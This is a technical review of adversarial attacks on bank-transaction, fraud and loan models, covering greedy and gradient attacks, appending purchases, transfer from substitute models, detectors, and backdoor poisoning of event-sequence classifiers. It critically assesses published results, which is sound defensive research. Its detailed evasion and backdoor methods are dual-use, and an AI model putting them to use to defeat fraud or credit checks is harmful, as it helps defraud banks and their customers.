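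Finally, some predictions are close to the threshold at which the label changes. In the additive model, two purchases of weight −0.4 reverse the prediction for a customer with a risk of 0.65, whereas a customer with a risk of 0.95 needs eight. A weak model's predictions are therefore often easy to reverse. The target model for customers' gender in Fursov and colleagues' language-model study was right 68% of the time. If its probabilities matched its accuracy, its average confidence was also about 0.68, not far from the threshold of 0.5. *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) combines sensitivity to individual features with the decision boundary in a single robustness measure that requires no attack.

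But closeness to the threshold can't be the whole explanation. The 2020 attackability paper also trained an LSTM to predict heart disease from the records of 7,314 patients. The model was 93% accurate, but a search that could add or delete any code at any visit reversed its predictions with an average of one change per patient, so a single change was enough in practically every record attacked. This was true even when the search had to make the model give the wrong label a probability of 0.7.

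That result needs careful interpretation because the search could choose from 826,000 single changes to each record (200 visit slots times 4,130 possible codes), including changes to empty slots where the patient had no visit. No clinical rules excluded implausible changes. A new code for heart failure should raise a patient's estimated risk, so a model that responded to it would be working properly. Most changes also seem to have had little effect, since a search that tried a few randomly chosen candidates at each step succeeded for only 10% to 25% of patients within its one-minute limit.

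### How hard the right edits are to find

A few powerful edits are dangerous only if an attacker can find them. For a history of 300 events and a list of 400 codes, there are about 7.1 billion ways to replace two events, and the number grows rapidly with each additional replacement. Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. But an attacker doesn't need the best set, so this difficulty offers less protection than it seems to.

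The usual shortcut is greedy search, which finds the best single edit, keeps it, and then finds the best edit to add. For two replacements in this example, greedy search scores about 239,000 histories. In the additive model it also finds the best possible attack, because the contribution of one edit doesn't depend on the others. The theory of attacks on discrete data is mostly about how far a real model can depart from additivity before greedy search fails.

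Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only events in the set S. The function f is submodular if an extra event never helps more when the attacker already controls a larger set. In symbols, f(X ∪ {x}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {x}) − f(Y) whenever X is a subset of Y and x is outside Y. When f is submodular, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

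Lei and colleagues proved that two kinds of network have this property under narrow conditions. The convolutional network must have filter windows that don't overlap and non-negative output weights, and the attacker may use only replacements that don't lower any filter's response. The recurrent network must have a single hidden unit, positive recurrent and output weights, and an activation function that rises more and more slowly. The proofs don't cover transformers or ordinary GRUs and LSTMs, which have hundreds of hidden units and weights of both signs. Greedy attacks can still work on networks outside the proofs. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, they cut the accuracy of an LSTM with 512 hidden units on news articles from 93.3% to 16.5%.

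Even where the guarantee applies, greedy search may fail to reverse the decision. If the best attack would raise the score for the wrong label from 0 to 0.7, the guarantee is only that greedy search will reach at least 0.44, which is below a threshold of 0.5.

The 2020 attackability paper relaxes the requirement with a submodularity ratio, γ. For any set of edits, divide the sum of the gains from making each edit alone by the gain from making them all together; γ is the lowest value this ratio takes. If two edits raise the score by 0.1 each when made alone but by 0.4 together, the ratio for that pair is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Greedy search achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, so a γ of 0.5 guarantees 39%. If a model reacts only to a particular drug together with a particular diagnosis, neither edit changes the score alone, so γ is zero and greedy search has nothing to guide it to the pair.

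The paper derives a lower bound on γ from how sharply the model's output curves, and calculates it for a simple recurrent network with sigmoid or tanh activations, without requiring positive weights. Even when a recurrent network satisfies the theorem, the bound can be too weak to be useful to an attacker. For a model whose output is not concave, the general form is γ ≥ 1/(2ψM) with ψ = 1 + k²|m|/(2‖∇f‖²), where M and m bound the curvature, k is the edit budget and ∇f is the gradient for the edited codes. If M = 1, m = −1 and ‖∇f‖² = 0.5, a budget of two gives γ ≥ 0.1, which guarantees about 10% of the best attack's effect. A budget of ten guarantees about 0.5%.

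The paper's experiments compared an ordinary LSTM, one with positive weights to make the attack submodular, and one with randomly altered weights. On the heart-disease data, the paper's faster greedy method typically needed 1.92 changed codes for the ordinary model, 1.44 for the positive-weight model and 2.96 for the altered one. This fits the prediction that submodular models are easier to attack. But the slower search, with up to an hour to run, needed an average of one change for all three. Every model had a short attack, and the models differed in how quickly it could be found. A model may therefore be no more robust just because a fast search needs more changes to fool it.

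Instead of placing conditions on the weights, Orsini and colleagues require the model to be smooth, meaning that its output is differentiable and doesn't change too abruptly. Their guarantee is about the margin, which is the gap in confidence between the right label and the most likely wrong one. When the best attack would reduce the margin to exactly zero, greedy search leaves a margin of at most e^(−γ). This is 0.37 if γ is 1, but 0.90 if γ is 0.1, and the margin can never exceed 1 anyway. Recurrent networks with smooth activations meet the condition. Transformers with smooth activations do too, at least formally, because a finite list of codes and a fixed maximum length keep their inputs within bounds. But attention compares events with one another, so a pair of edits can have effects that neither edit has alone, and γ may be close to zero.

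In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (2022), Bao, Han and colleagues apply greedy search to certifying that a model is robust. They state that it works for any measurable classifier with a mild smoothness constraint, which appears to include recurrent networks and transformers. A greedy guarantee can help a defender because it limits how much more any attack within the budget can achieve than greedy search did. Suppose greedy search raises the wrong label's score by only 0.1. If γ is 1, no attack within the budget can raise it by more than 0.16. If γ is 0.1, the limit is 1.05, which rules out nothing because scores can't rise by more than 1. Mild smoothness may be enough for a theorem, but a useful certificate needs a high enough γ for the particular model. Proofs based on randomly deleting events avoid this requirement.

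An attacker who knows the model completely can sometimes do better than greedy search. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) treats each version of an input as a point in a graph and each permitted edit as a link between points. The route-finding algorithm A* then finds the successful attack that changes the input least. An efficient search requires the input's distance from the decision boundary in continuous space, which is hard to compute for a large recurrent network or a transformer.

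### Large pre-trained models

Nubank, Revolut and Epic now train much larger models on much longer histories, and it is unclear whether this makes single events matter more or less. The models should learn rare codes better, since even a code that makes up one event in a million appears about 24,000 times in the training data for Revolut's PRAGMA. But the bank has far fewer labelled defaults, so what a model learns about the link between a rare code and default may still depend on a handful of customers.

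A transformer can pay more attention to some codes than others, and a good clinical model should, because one new cancer diagnosis ought to outweigh years of routine blood tests. Longer records leave more room for a single code's influence to be diluted. In Epic's model, a prescription for low-dose aspirin takes up less than 0.2% of an average patient's record. The ability to pick out an important event from a long record helps make these models accurate, but an attacker can exploit it.

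Epic calculates scores from simulated futures, which adds another source of instability. With 60 simulated futures and a true probability of 0.15, the score has a standard error of about 0.046 from chance alone. A second run on an unchanged record could therefore change the decision for a patient near the threshold. An experimenter who edited one code and saw the score fall by 0.04 would have to repeat the simulations many times to know whether the edit had any effect.

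Gains in accuracy can't settle the question, since the heart-disease LSTM was accurate and its predictions were still easy to reverse. A direct test would remove or add one event at a time, record the largest change in each customer's score, and compare a pre-trained transformer with a small GRU on the same histories. It would also have to remove or add pairs of events, because two edits together may change a transformer's score even if neither does alone.

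## How attacks choose codes, and what they did to models of bank customers

If a bank customer has 300 recorded payments and the bank uses about 1,000 merchant codes, there are roughly 10⁴⁸ ways to replace the codes of ten payments. Even if the customer can only append ten new payments, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences of codes, too many for any computer to score. A greedy search chooses the code for one payment at a time. It tries 1,000 codes in each of ten rounds, so it scores only 10,000 histories.

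A loan applicant can't submit 10,000 applications, so an attacker who is applying for a loan would have to run the search on a substitute model. The published attacks differ mainly in how they choose which codes to try on that model.

### From a gradient to a code

Gradients can cut the number of trials further. Suppose a toy model stores four codes as vectors, with A as (0, 0), B as (1, 0.2), C as (0.3, −0.9) and D as (−0.8, 0.5). An attacker wants to replace an A. On the substitute model, the gradient of the error with respect to that event's vector is (0.4, −0.1), so the error grows as the vector's first number rises and, more slowly, as its second falls.

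The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from image research, uses only the signs of the gradient to move each number by a fixed step, ε. With ε = 1, it goes from A to (1, −1). There is no code at that point, so it then moves to the nearest one, C.

HotFlip, which comes from research on text, estimates the effect of every possible replacement directly by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the old vector and the new one. This gives 0.38 for B, 0.21 for C and −0.37 for D, so HotFlip picks B. One gradient calculation is enough to rank every code at every position in a history, but the estimates are rough because the codes' vectors are far apart. To change several events, HotFlip chooses replacements greedily or uses beam search, which keeps several of the best partial attacks at each step.

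FGSM can also leave a history unchanged. With ε = 0.1, the toy step ends at (0.1, −0.1), where the nearest code is still A. This probably happened in Fursov and colleagues' language-model study, where FGSM made an average of 0.33 changes per history when it attacked a model that predicts customers' age group. Any altered history has at least one change, so at least two thirds of the histories must have been unaltered. FGSM's poor score on that task is therefore weak evidence that the model was robust.

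### Letting a language model suggest the codes

Gradient attacks do not account for whether a customer would plausibly visit the merchants they select. SamplingFool, a simple attack from the same study, uses no gradients and draws plausible replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden events. For the hidden event in the toy history A, B, ?, A, such a model might give A a probability of 50%, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%. SamplingFool samples from these probabilities to produce many altered histories, then keeps the one that does the most damage on the substitute model. A setting called the temperature can make the probabilities more equal, which produces more varied but less plausible histories.

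DILMA, short for "differentiable language model attack", goes further and adjusts the language model itself for each history it attacks. It draws an altered history x′ from the language model, calculates a loss, changes the language model slightly to reduce that loss, and repeats. The loss is

L = β(1 − DL(x′, x))² − log(1 − C_y(x′)).

DL(x′, x) estimates how many insertions, deletions and replacements separate x′ from the original history x. The first term is zero when there is exactly one change, grows with the square of any further changes, and also penalises a history with no change. C_y(x′) is the substitute's probability for the true label y. The second term is close to zero when that probability is close to zero, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The weight β sets the balance between limiting extra changes and lowering the probability.

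Suppose one candidate changes a single event and lowers the true label's probability to 0.6, while another changes three events and lowers it to 0.2. With β = 1 their losses are 0.92 and 4.22, so DILMA favours the single change, even though that change wouldn't reverse a decision with a threshold of 0.5. With β = 0.1 the losses are 0.92 and 0.62, so DILMA favours the three changes.

Two steps in calculating this loss have no useful derivative, so DILMA approximates them. The first is counting edits, so a separate neural network, trained on about two million pairs of sequences, estimates the count. The second is drawing a code at random, for which DILMA uses a technique known as Gumbel-Softmax. It uses a real code to calculate the loss but a smooth blend of codes to work out how to adjust the language model. Finally, DILMA selects the candidate with the fewest changes among those that fool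 the substitute model. A variant called DILMA with sampling draws several candidates in each round and generally did better than the basic version.

### A score that mixes success with economy

Fursov and colleagues compared the attacks by normalised accuracy drop (NAD):

NAD = (1/N) Σ 1{Cᵗ(x_i) ≠ Cᵗ(x′_i)} / WER(x_i, x′_i).

Here Cᵗ is the target's predicted label, N is the number of histories, and WER, the word error rate, is the number of changed events. An attack scores 1 if it reverses a prediction with one change, 0.5 if it needs two, and 0 if the prediction stays the same. A NAD of 0.5 can therefore mean that the attack reversed half the predictions with one change each or all of them with two changes each.

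NAD figures from different papers may not be comparable, because the formula varies. In Fursov and colleagues' embedding-space study, a reversed prediction scores (L − WER)/(L − 1), where L is the length of the longer sequence. An attack that reverses a prediction with five changes to a history of ten events scores 0.56 under this formula and 0.2 under the other.

In the language-model study, Fursov and colleagues attacked a small GRU, using a convolutional substitute to plan the attacks. They trained the substitute on half of the target's data, which is a generous assumption about what an outsider could obtain. The table gives the NAD of four attacks before and after they retrained the target with 5,000 attacked examples and their correct labels.

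| Attack | Gender, before → after | Age group, before → after | Insurance claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.97 → 0.10 | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.21 → 0.03 |
| FGSM | 0.92 → 0.59 | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.04 |
| SamplingFool | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| DILMA with sampling | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.06 → 0.06 |

On the gender task, HotFlip made an average of 1.01 changes, so replacing a single event reversed nearly every prediction. Adversarial training removed most of HotFlip's effect but made almost no difference to DILMA with sampling.

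This test of the defence is less demanding than it seems. The average number of changes was the same before and after retraining, which suggests that Fursov and colleagues didn't plan new attacks for the retrained model. If so, HotFlip's fall to 0.10 shows only that the retrained model resisted replacements chosen using the old substitute model. An attacker who retrained the substitute in the same way might find other replacements that work.

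When SamplingFool or DILMA changes a model's prediction, the new prediction is not necessarily a mistake. Both attacks replace events with other plausible events, and in a history of about ten events, one different purchase can be real evidence about who the customer is. Both target models were also often wrong even without an attack. The age model, which chose among four groups, was right 46% of the time, and Fursov and colleagues attribute SamplingFool's win over DILMA on the age task to the low quality of that model.

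Researchers can ask people whether an altered text has kept its meaning, but nobody can run the same check on merchant codes. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) tested a revised DILMA in *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* and had five crowd workers read each of 200 altered film-review sentences. The majority chose the original label for only about 70% of the sentences, whichever attack had altered them. Some of the rest may have been hard to judge even before they were altered, but others had probably lost their original meaning, in which case the classifier was right to change its prediction.

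### Insurance claims labelled as health records

According to the abstract of the language-model study, the DILMA attack works on bank transactions, electronic health records and text, and resists adversarial training and detectors. On the dataset labelled "EHR", however, the model's task is to detect insurance fraud. Each sequence lists a patient's visits, with a drug code and the amount spent. In the embedding-space study, Fursov and colleagues describe insurance data of this kind from 381,013 patients. In both studies, 1.5% of cases are fraudulent.

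A program that always answered "no fraud" would be right 98.5% of the time on such data, so the target model's 99% accuracy is weak evidence that it had learned to recognise fraud.

No attack scored more than 0.21 on the insurance dataset, and DILMA scored 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the version. A second network, which Fursov and colleagues trained to distinguish attacked sequences from real ones, also detected all three versions of DILMA easily, with a ROC AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. They write that such detectors did only slightly better than guessing against DILMA and SamplingFool. On the insurance data this is true only of SamplingFool, at 0.52, and SamplingFool changed almost none of the classifier's predictions there. On the two banking tasks, DILMA with sampling was harder to detect than HotFlip, with detector scores of 0.57 for age and 0.83 for gender, against 0.99 for HotFlip on both. The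 abstract's general claim therefore has some support from the bank data and very little from the "health records".

The insurance model is still vulnerable despite its low NAD. HotFlip lowered the probability of the true label by an average of 0.61, using about two changes per patient. Since NAD divides each success by the number of changes, a score of 0.21 could mean that the attack reversed about 40% of predictions.

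A bigger problem with these figures is that a change in the predicted label in either direction counts as a success for all the attacks, and nearly all the patients are honest. If the test sample contained the usual 1.5% of fraud, an attack that hid every fraudulent case with one change, and did nothing else, would have a NAD of 0.015. Almost all of HotFlip's score must therefore come from making honest patients look fraudulent, which doesn't help a fraudster.

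The same objection applies to the most dramatic result in the embedding-space study. HotFlip cut the accuracy of a simple logistic regression on the insurance data by 92 percentage points, but it edited nearly half of each sequence. If the test data had the usual share of fraud, newly missed frauds could account for at most 1.5 of those points. Neither study shows how easily a dishonest clinic could avoid detection.

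### Adding purchases to a customer's history

Fursov and colleagues' 2021 study of transaction records compares attacks that replace events with attacks that only add new ones at the end, as a real customer would have to. The models predict age group (on two datasets, Age 1 and Age 2), churn (whether the customer leaves the bank) and credit default; none detects fraud.

One of the appending attacks, Concat FGSM, adds placeholder events to the end of a history and changes only those. Another, sequential Concat SamplingFool, adds one event at a time, each time drawing candidates from a language model and keeping the one that most reduces the probability the substitute model assigns to the correct label. In the main experiments, the target and the substitute were both GRUs, trained on different customers. Fursov and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 test histories. The table gives the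 share of the target's predictions that changed.

| Task | Target's accuracy | Two events appended (sequential Concat SamplingFool) | Four events appended, six for default (Concat FGSM) | Events replaced (FGSM, with average number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 56% | 55% | 53% | 51% (1.8) |
| Age 2 | 66% | 88% | 81% | 79% (3.5) |
| Churn | 67% | 45% | 54% | 53% (8.7) |
| Credit default | 86% | not reported | 56% | 33% (8.4) |

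These percentages depend on how one reads the paper's main measure, adversarial accuracy. Fursov and colleagues describe it as the share of customers whom the target model still classifies correctly after the attack, but their formula counts all customers whose predicted label stays the same, whether or not it was right. The difference matters because these models are often wrong even before an attack. On Age 1, the two-event attack left an adversarial accuracy of 0.45. This means that accuracy fell 11 percentage points from 0.56 if the description is right, or that the attack changed 55% of the predictions if the formula is right.

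The paper's NAD column supports the formula. When an attack appends exactly two events, NAD should be half the share of changed predictions, and almost every entry fits. The important exception is the 88% on Age 2. That attack's NAD of 0.39 implies that only 78% of predictions changed, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

The doubtful 88% matters because it is the only one of Fursov and colleagues' main results that supports their claim that changing no more than two events on average fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. Appending two events changed 55% of predictions on Age 1 and 45% on churn, and the best attack on credit default needed six additions to change 56%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, nonetheless repeats the claim that altering one or two records succeeds at a rate above 0.8 when the attacker doesn't know the model.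 A bank that relied on the survey would overestimate how easily such an attacker could change its predictions.

The results tables also have no row for purchases chosen at random, so it's hard to say how much the attack algorithms contribute. A four-way age classifier that is right 56% of the time might change many of its predictions after any two purchases.

For credit default, as for insurance fraud, the direction of the change is unclear. An applicant wants a high-risk label to become a low-risk one, but the 56% also includes customers whom the attack turned into apparent defaulters. The dataset description is also puzzling. Fursov and colleagues list 3.1 million transactions from 332,216 customers, about nine each, yet they give the average history as 268 transactions. Of the four results, the default result is the closest to a decision someone would pay to reverse, so repeating it on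 better-documented data, with separate figures for refused applicants, would be more useful than another age experiment.

Appending transactions was about as effective as replacing them, and on the credit default task it was more effective and needed fewer changes. Preventing attackers from altering existing transactions therefore protects a bank less than one might hope. On the churn task, customers with longer histories were harder to attack, and the attacks had to add more transactions, as one would expect if the GRU dilutes the effect of each event.

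### When the attacker's model is different

An outsider may not know whether a bank uses a recurrent or a convolutional network, so Fursov and colleagues repeated the experiments with the attacker using a different type of network from the bank's. For comparison, they also let the attacker use the target model itself. The table shows the share of predictions that Concat FGSM changed, again with four appended events for the first three tasks and six for default.

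| Task | GRU target, known to the attacker | GRU target, GRU substitute | LSTM target, convolutional substitute | Convolutional target, GRU substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 100% | 53% | 70% | 98% |
| Age 2 | 95% | 81% | 20% | not reported |
| Churn | 65% | 54% | 57% | 47% |
| Credit default | 86% | 56% | 36% | 50% |

Access to the model's parameters always raised the attack's success rate, nearly doubling it on Age 1. Keeping the parameters secret therefore gives some protection, but an attacker without them could still change about half the predictions on most tasks.

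Fursov and colleagues write that attacks get markedly worse when the target and substitute have different architectures, but that Concat FGSM still works reasonably well. With an LSTM target and a convolutional substitute, success fell from 81% to 20% on Age 2 but rose on Age 1. On Age 2, the additions on average slightly raised the target's confidence in its original prediction. The target changed from a GRU to an LSTM at the same time as the substitute changed, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the drop on Age 2 came from poor transfer or from a target that was harder to attack.

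The best evidence that two purchases can be enough to change a prediction comes from these mismatched tests, which are in an appendix. On Age 1, appending two events chosen by attacking a GRU changed 91% of a convolutional network's predictions. This would make sense if the network keeps only each filter's strongest response, but the same attack changed only 37% of predictions on churn, so the architecture can't fully explain the result.

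Fursov and colleagues suggest that appending works well against recurrent networks because these favour the latest events, but they didn't test this.

### How much the amounts matter

Fursov and colleagues tested whether an attack on Age 1 needs expensive purchases, which few customers could afford. They appended one event and varied the limit on its amount from 300 to 100,000 units of the dataset's currency. The attack changed 91% of predictions even at the lowest limit, 80% at a limit of 1,000, and 99% at limits of 5,000 and 10,000. Higher limits may have helped somewhat, but the success rate did not rise steadily. The amount probably mattered little because the model took most of its information from the merchant code.

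These success rates are suspiciously high. In the main experiments on the same dataset, four appended events changed 100% of predictions when the attacker knew the target model, but only 53% when the attacker had to use a substitute. Changing up to 99% with one event suggests that the attacker knew the target, but the paper doesn't specify which model the attacker could use. The comparison between small and large amounts is still informative, but the 91% figure can't be used to estimate what an outsider could achieve with one cheap purchase.

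An age model may also be a poor guide to how much transaction amounts matter in lending, where they are direct evidence of a customer's ability to repay. A default model that relied more on amounts would be more expensive to fool this way.

### Retraining and detection

Adversarial training worked well against most of these attacks. On Age 2, about 15,000 attacked histories with correct labels were enough to make a GRU robust to a particular attack. The target model was trained on only about 4,500 customers, so the bank would need more than three attacked histories for each real one. SamplingFool still worked after the retraining, though less well than before, as it had on the bank data in 2020.

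A defence against one known attack may not stop a new one. Competing teams later attacked and defended transaction models in a tournament that Zaytsev and colleagues describe, which is a better test of defences.

Fursov and colleagues also trained a GRU to distinguish attacked histories from real ones. Half the test histories were attacked, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Attack | Detector's accuracy across the four tasks |
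|---|---|
| Concat FGSM (appended events) | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Concat SamplingFool (appended events) | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| FGSM (replaced events) | 0.49 to 0.95 |
| SamplingFool (replaced events) | 0.42 to 0.66 |

The attacks that a customer could carry out were thus the easiest to detect. The one attack that escaped detection, SamplingFool, has to change past events. It replaced about 13 per history on Age 1, which would take write access to the bank's database.

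Concat FGSM is easy to detect partly because it keeps using the same codes. On Age 1 it used only 8% of the dataset's 187 codes, or about 15, and only 11% of the events it added had a code already in the customer's history. Its histories scored as less plausible under a language model than ones with codes picked at random. Concat SamplingFool used far more codes, and more than half of the events it added had codes already in the customer's history. The detector still flagged it, so variety alone is apparently not enough to make an added event look natural.

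These results are less reassuring for a bank than they look, because the detector had trained on examples of the same attack it was tested on, and a real attacker could use a different one. Attacked histories would also be rare, so most of the customers the detector flagged could be honest. Suppose one customer in 1,000 attacks the model, and the detector is right 97% of the time for both attackers and honest customers. Among 100,000 customers, it would flag 97 of the 100 attackers and about 3,000 honest customers. The bank could use a flag to prompt a closer look at an application, but refusing a loan because of it would be unfair to most of the people flagged.

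### Larger models and newer attacks

The bank results from 2020 and 2021 come from small networks. The GRU in the language-model study classified each customer from about ten transactions, whereas Visa's *TREASURE* transformer takes up to 512, which covers more than two years for most cardholders.

Experiments on text give weak evidence that size and pre-training make a model harder to attack. In the 2020 experiments on short film reviews, HotFlip had a NAD of 0.84 against a GRU. In the 2021 text study by Fursov and colleagues, its NAD on the same collection of reviews was only 0.02 against RoBERTa, a large pre-trained transformer, whose accuracy fell from 94% to 92%. DILMA still reduced RoBERTa's accuracy to 57%. The substitute and the test set-up had also changed since 2020, so the switch to RoBERTa may not fully explain HotFlip's failure. HotFlip was harder to detect than DILMA on three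 of the four text datasets, but an attack that changes so few predictions poses little threat.

Some newer designs give the attacker control of a smaller part of the input. *Looking around you* (Sokerin, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2025) combines a summary of a customer's own history with a second summary calculated from other customers' recent behaviour. If the second summary is a plain average over other customers, an extra purchase by the customer can't change it. In the most accurate version, the customer's own summary determines how much weight each of the other customers gets, so a purchase could affect both parts. The method is meant to improve accuracy, and any gain in robustness would need a separate test.

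*Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) continues the work on attacks that are hard to notice. A more unusual successor, *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026), describes a system in which a large language model reads a person's authenticated records and issues a credential, for example that someone knows a lot about home espresso. The person can't forge their purchase history because the system fetches it directly from the shop, but they can buy things to improve it, so the paper measures the attacker's budget in money.

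This is the same problem as the loan applicant's extra purchases, but with an explicit cost. Counting events treats a coffee and a refrigerator as equal, while a money budget rules out attacks that cost more than the credential is worth. Using real Amazon purchase data, Breckenridge and colleagues found that authentication made manipulation expensive, but a simple attack on a modest budget still noticeably shifted the language model's score. They regard this as a lower bound on what a better attack could do. The experiment is more useful for designing a similar test for lending than for predicting its outcome, because a shifted score is a weaker result than a reversed decision and expertise in espresso is partly a matter of opinion.

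### Backdoors

A poisoning attack can give a model a backdoor, so that a particular code or short sequence of codes makes it return the result the attacker wants. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun et al., 2023) tested this on bank customers' merchant codes, with models that predicted churn, age group and marital status. The basic attack added a rare code to the end of 10% of the training histories and reversed those customers' labels. On the churn data, one or two rare codes triggered the backdoor, while very common codes had to appear four or five times. This supports the suspicion that rare codes are a weak point, at least when the attacker can influence training. With the LSTM, the trigger worked only at the very end of a history on one dataset, but anywhere in the history on another.

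Two other versions require access to the model. In weight poisoning, the attacker takes a finished model and changes only the embeddings of two rare codes. The model's accuracy on ordinary customers stays the same, so a routine check would not reveal the change. But the attack worked with all four network types only when the models predicted marital status. In that task, the poisoned models gave the attacker's intended label to 82% to 86% of customers with a trigger. For churn and age, that share ranged from 41% to 76%, depending on the network.

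The most effective version adds a detector for the trigger and a separate output that takes over when the detector finds it. It produced the intended label in 95% to nearly 100% of cases. To use it, an attacker would have to replace the bank's model with one of a different design, which an engineer or software supplier might be able to do but a customer could not. The replacement and the original gave the same prediction for only 71% to 89% of ordinary customers, although Ermilova and colleagues emphasise how closely the two models resemble each other. A bank that compared the predictions one by one would notice the difference, unless its own retraining regularly changed as many.

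The original models were also weak, with accuracies between 55% and 64% on data where guessing gives 50%. It is unclear from these datasets whether a backdoor would be harder to hide in a model whose predictions follow clear patterns. The share of training data that must be poisoned is a more practical obstacle. *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models* (2024), which concerns computer logs, also assumes that the attacker alters a tenth of the training sequences. In a bank with a million customers, that would be 100,000 histories, far more than a fraud ring with a few hundred accounts could alter. Someone with access to the model file needs to change only two rows of a table, but the bank can detect this by comparing the file in use with the one it approved.

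## Attacks on payment-fraud detectors under realistic limits

A payment-fraud detector scores individual payments rather than customers. Past payments affect the score mainly through aggregates, such as the number of payments in the last day, their total, and whether the recipient is new. The thief chooses the new payment but usually can't see or alter the aggregates. Because frauds are rare, a bank can stop only the few payments that look riskiest.

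Standard attack algorithms edit the numbers that the model reads, which is harder to do with real payments when those numbers are aggregates. Suppose a customer has made two transfers today for a total of €100, and a thief adds one of €500. The bank's row now has a count of 3, a sum of €600 and a mean of €200. An algorithm might find that the row would pass if the mean were changed to €50, but three payments totalling €600 cannot have that mean. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* that a thief can only submit payments, and there may be no payment that produces the row the algorithm has found. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) adds that most attacks were built for static systems, whereas many real ones process a continuous stream of data.

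### Choosing the amount and the moment

Carminati and colleagues consider a thief who has taken over a customer's online banking, can see a month of past payments, and wants to send money to an accomplice. The thief can choose the amount and time of a payment but can't change the fact that the accomplice's account is new to the victim. A large banking group supplied two real datasets. The target detectors used 470,801 payments by 58,481 customers, and an outside attacker trained a substitute detector on 548,833 payments from earlier years. The data contained no frauds, so the researchers added artificial ones modelled on real schemes, at a rate of about 1%.

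The attacker fixes an amount and then considers candidate times for the payment. These are the moments just after each past payment, and just after that payment drops out of the one-hour, one-day, one-week and one-month windows. If the victim paid a bill at 10:00 on 3 March, one candidate is just after 10:00 on 4 March, when the bill drops out of the daily total. The attacker calculates the aggregates that each candidate payment would produce, runs the substitute on them, and makes only the payments that the substitute accepts. Every row the attack produces is possible because it comes from an actual payment.

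The researchers tried three plans for each victim: twenty payments of €2,500, ten of €10,000, or five of €15,000. The table gives the range across the three plans for an attacker who knew nothing about the target. Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of payments.

| Detector | Ordinary artificial frauds missed | Attack payments missed | Victims for whom the bank caught at least one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
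| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning (an autoencoder plus a random forest) | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

BankSealer's result is the least informative, although it attracts the most attention because the bank used the detector. BankSealer missed 89% of the ordinary artificial frauds, and it missed a smaller share of the attack payments under two of the three plans. The researchers had kept the settings of the bank's analysts, who mainly distrusted payments from abroad. The random forest gives much better evidence that the attack works, since its miss rate rose from 4% to at least 60%.

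The random forest still caught at least one payment for most victims. Carminati and colleagues regard this as a serious deterrent because the thief risks prosecution, but blocking a payment does not identify the thief, who may be using stolen credentials and someone else's account. With the random forest as the detector, the reported losses come to about €8,100 per victim for twenty small payments and €25,300 for five large ones. The plan with five large payments was also less likely to be detected.

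Partial knowledge of the detector barely helped attackers. The neural network missed 85–89% of payments from the outsider, 87–89% from an attacker who had the bank's training data, and 85–93% from one who knew how the bank calculated its aggregates. An attacker with a full copy of the detector was never caught, because they could test each payment in advance.

With five payments per victim, the fully informed attacker stole less than the outsider, although the paper treats the full-knowledge case as an upper bound on the bank's losses. Against the random forest, the informed attacker took €7.7 million and the outsider took €8.1 million. Against BankSealer, they took €5.3 million and €11.7 million, respectively. The informed attacker skipped every payment that the detector would have flagged, while the outsider tried more payments and accepted that some would fail. A bank that used the full-knowledge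 test as its worst case would therefore underestimate its possible losses.

### Legal values and a live system

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) uses a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applications and treats the 300 refused ones as fraud. The researchers' XGBoost model refused applications with a risk score above 0.192. It correctly refused 82 test applications, and the researchers then tried to get these accepted using three attacks from a standard toolkit.

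At first, all three attacks failed every time. The toolkit counted an attack as successful once the risk score fell below 0.5, so it stopped while the score was still high enough for the lender to refuse the application. After the researchers set the toolkit to the lender's actual threshold, all three attacks succeeded on all 82 applications. A lender that ran the toolkit with its default settings would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe from these attacks.

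The altered applications were often impossible. One attack, HopSkipJump, produced illegal values 87% of the time, such as a negative count or 0.4 in a yes-or-no field. The researchers corrected the record during the attack by rounding whole-number fields, raising negative values to zero, and keeping only the largest entry in each group of categories. They also added an editability vector, e, with eᵢ = 1 if the applicant can change field i and 0 otherwise. The attacks still succeeded every time, even though this vector froze credit history, age, guarantors, and a field for sex and marital status.

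They then made the attacks avoid fields that a human investigator would probably check. Their distance measure penalizes a change more heavily if the field is both likely to be checked and important to the model. With this measure, one of the attacks changed 214 checked fields across the 82 applications instead of 592, or fewer than three per application instead of about seven.

In one case, it was enough to change the applicant's checking account status from A12 (the dataset's code for a small positive balance) to A14 (no checking account), which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. If the account is at the same bank, the lender can look it up, so treating this field as editable overstates what an attacker could change.

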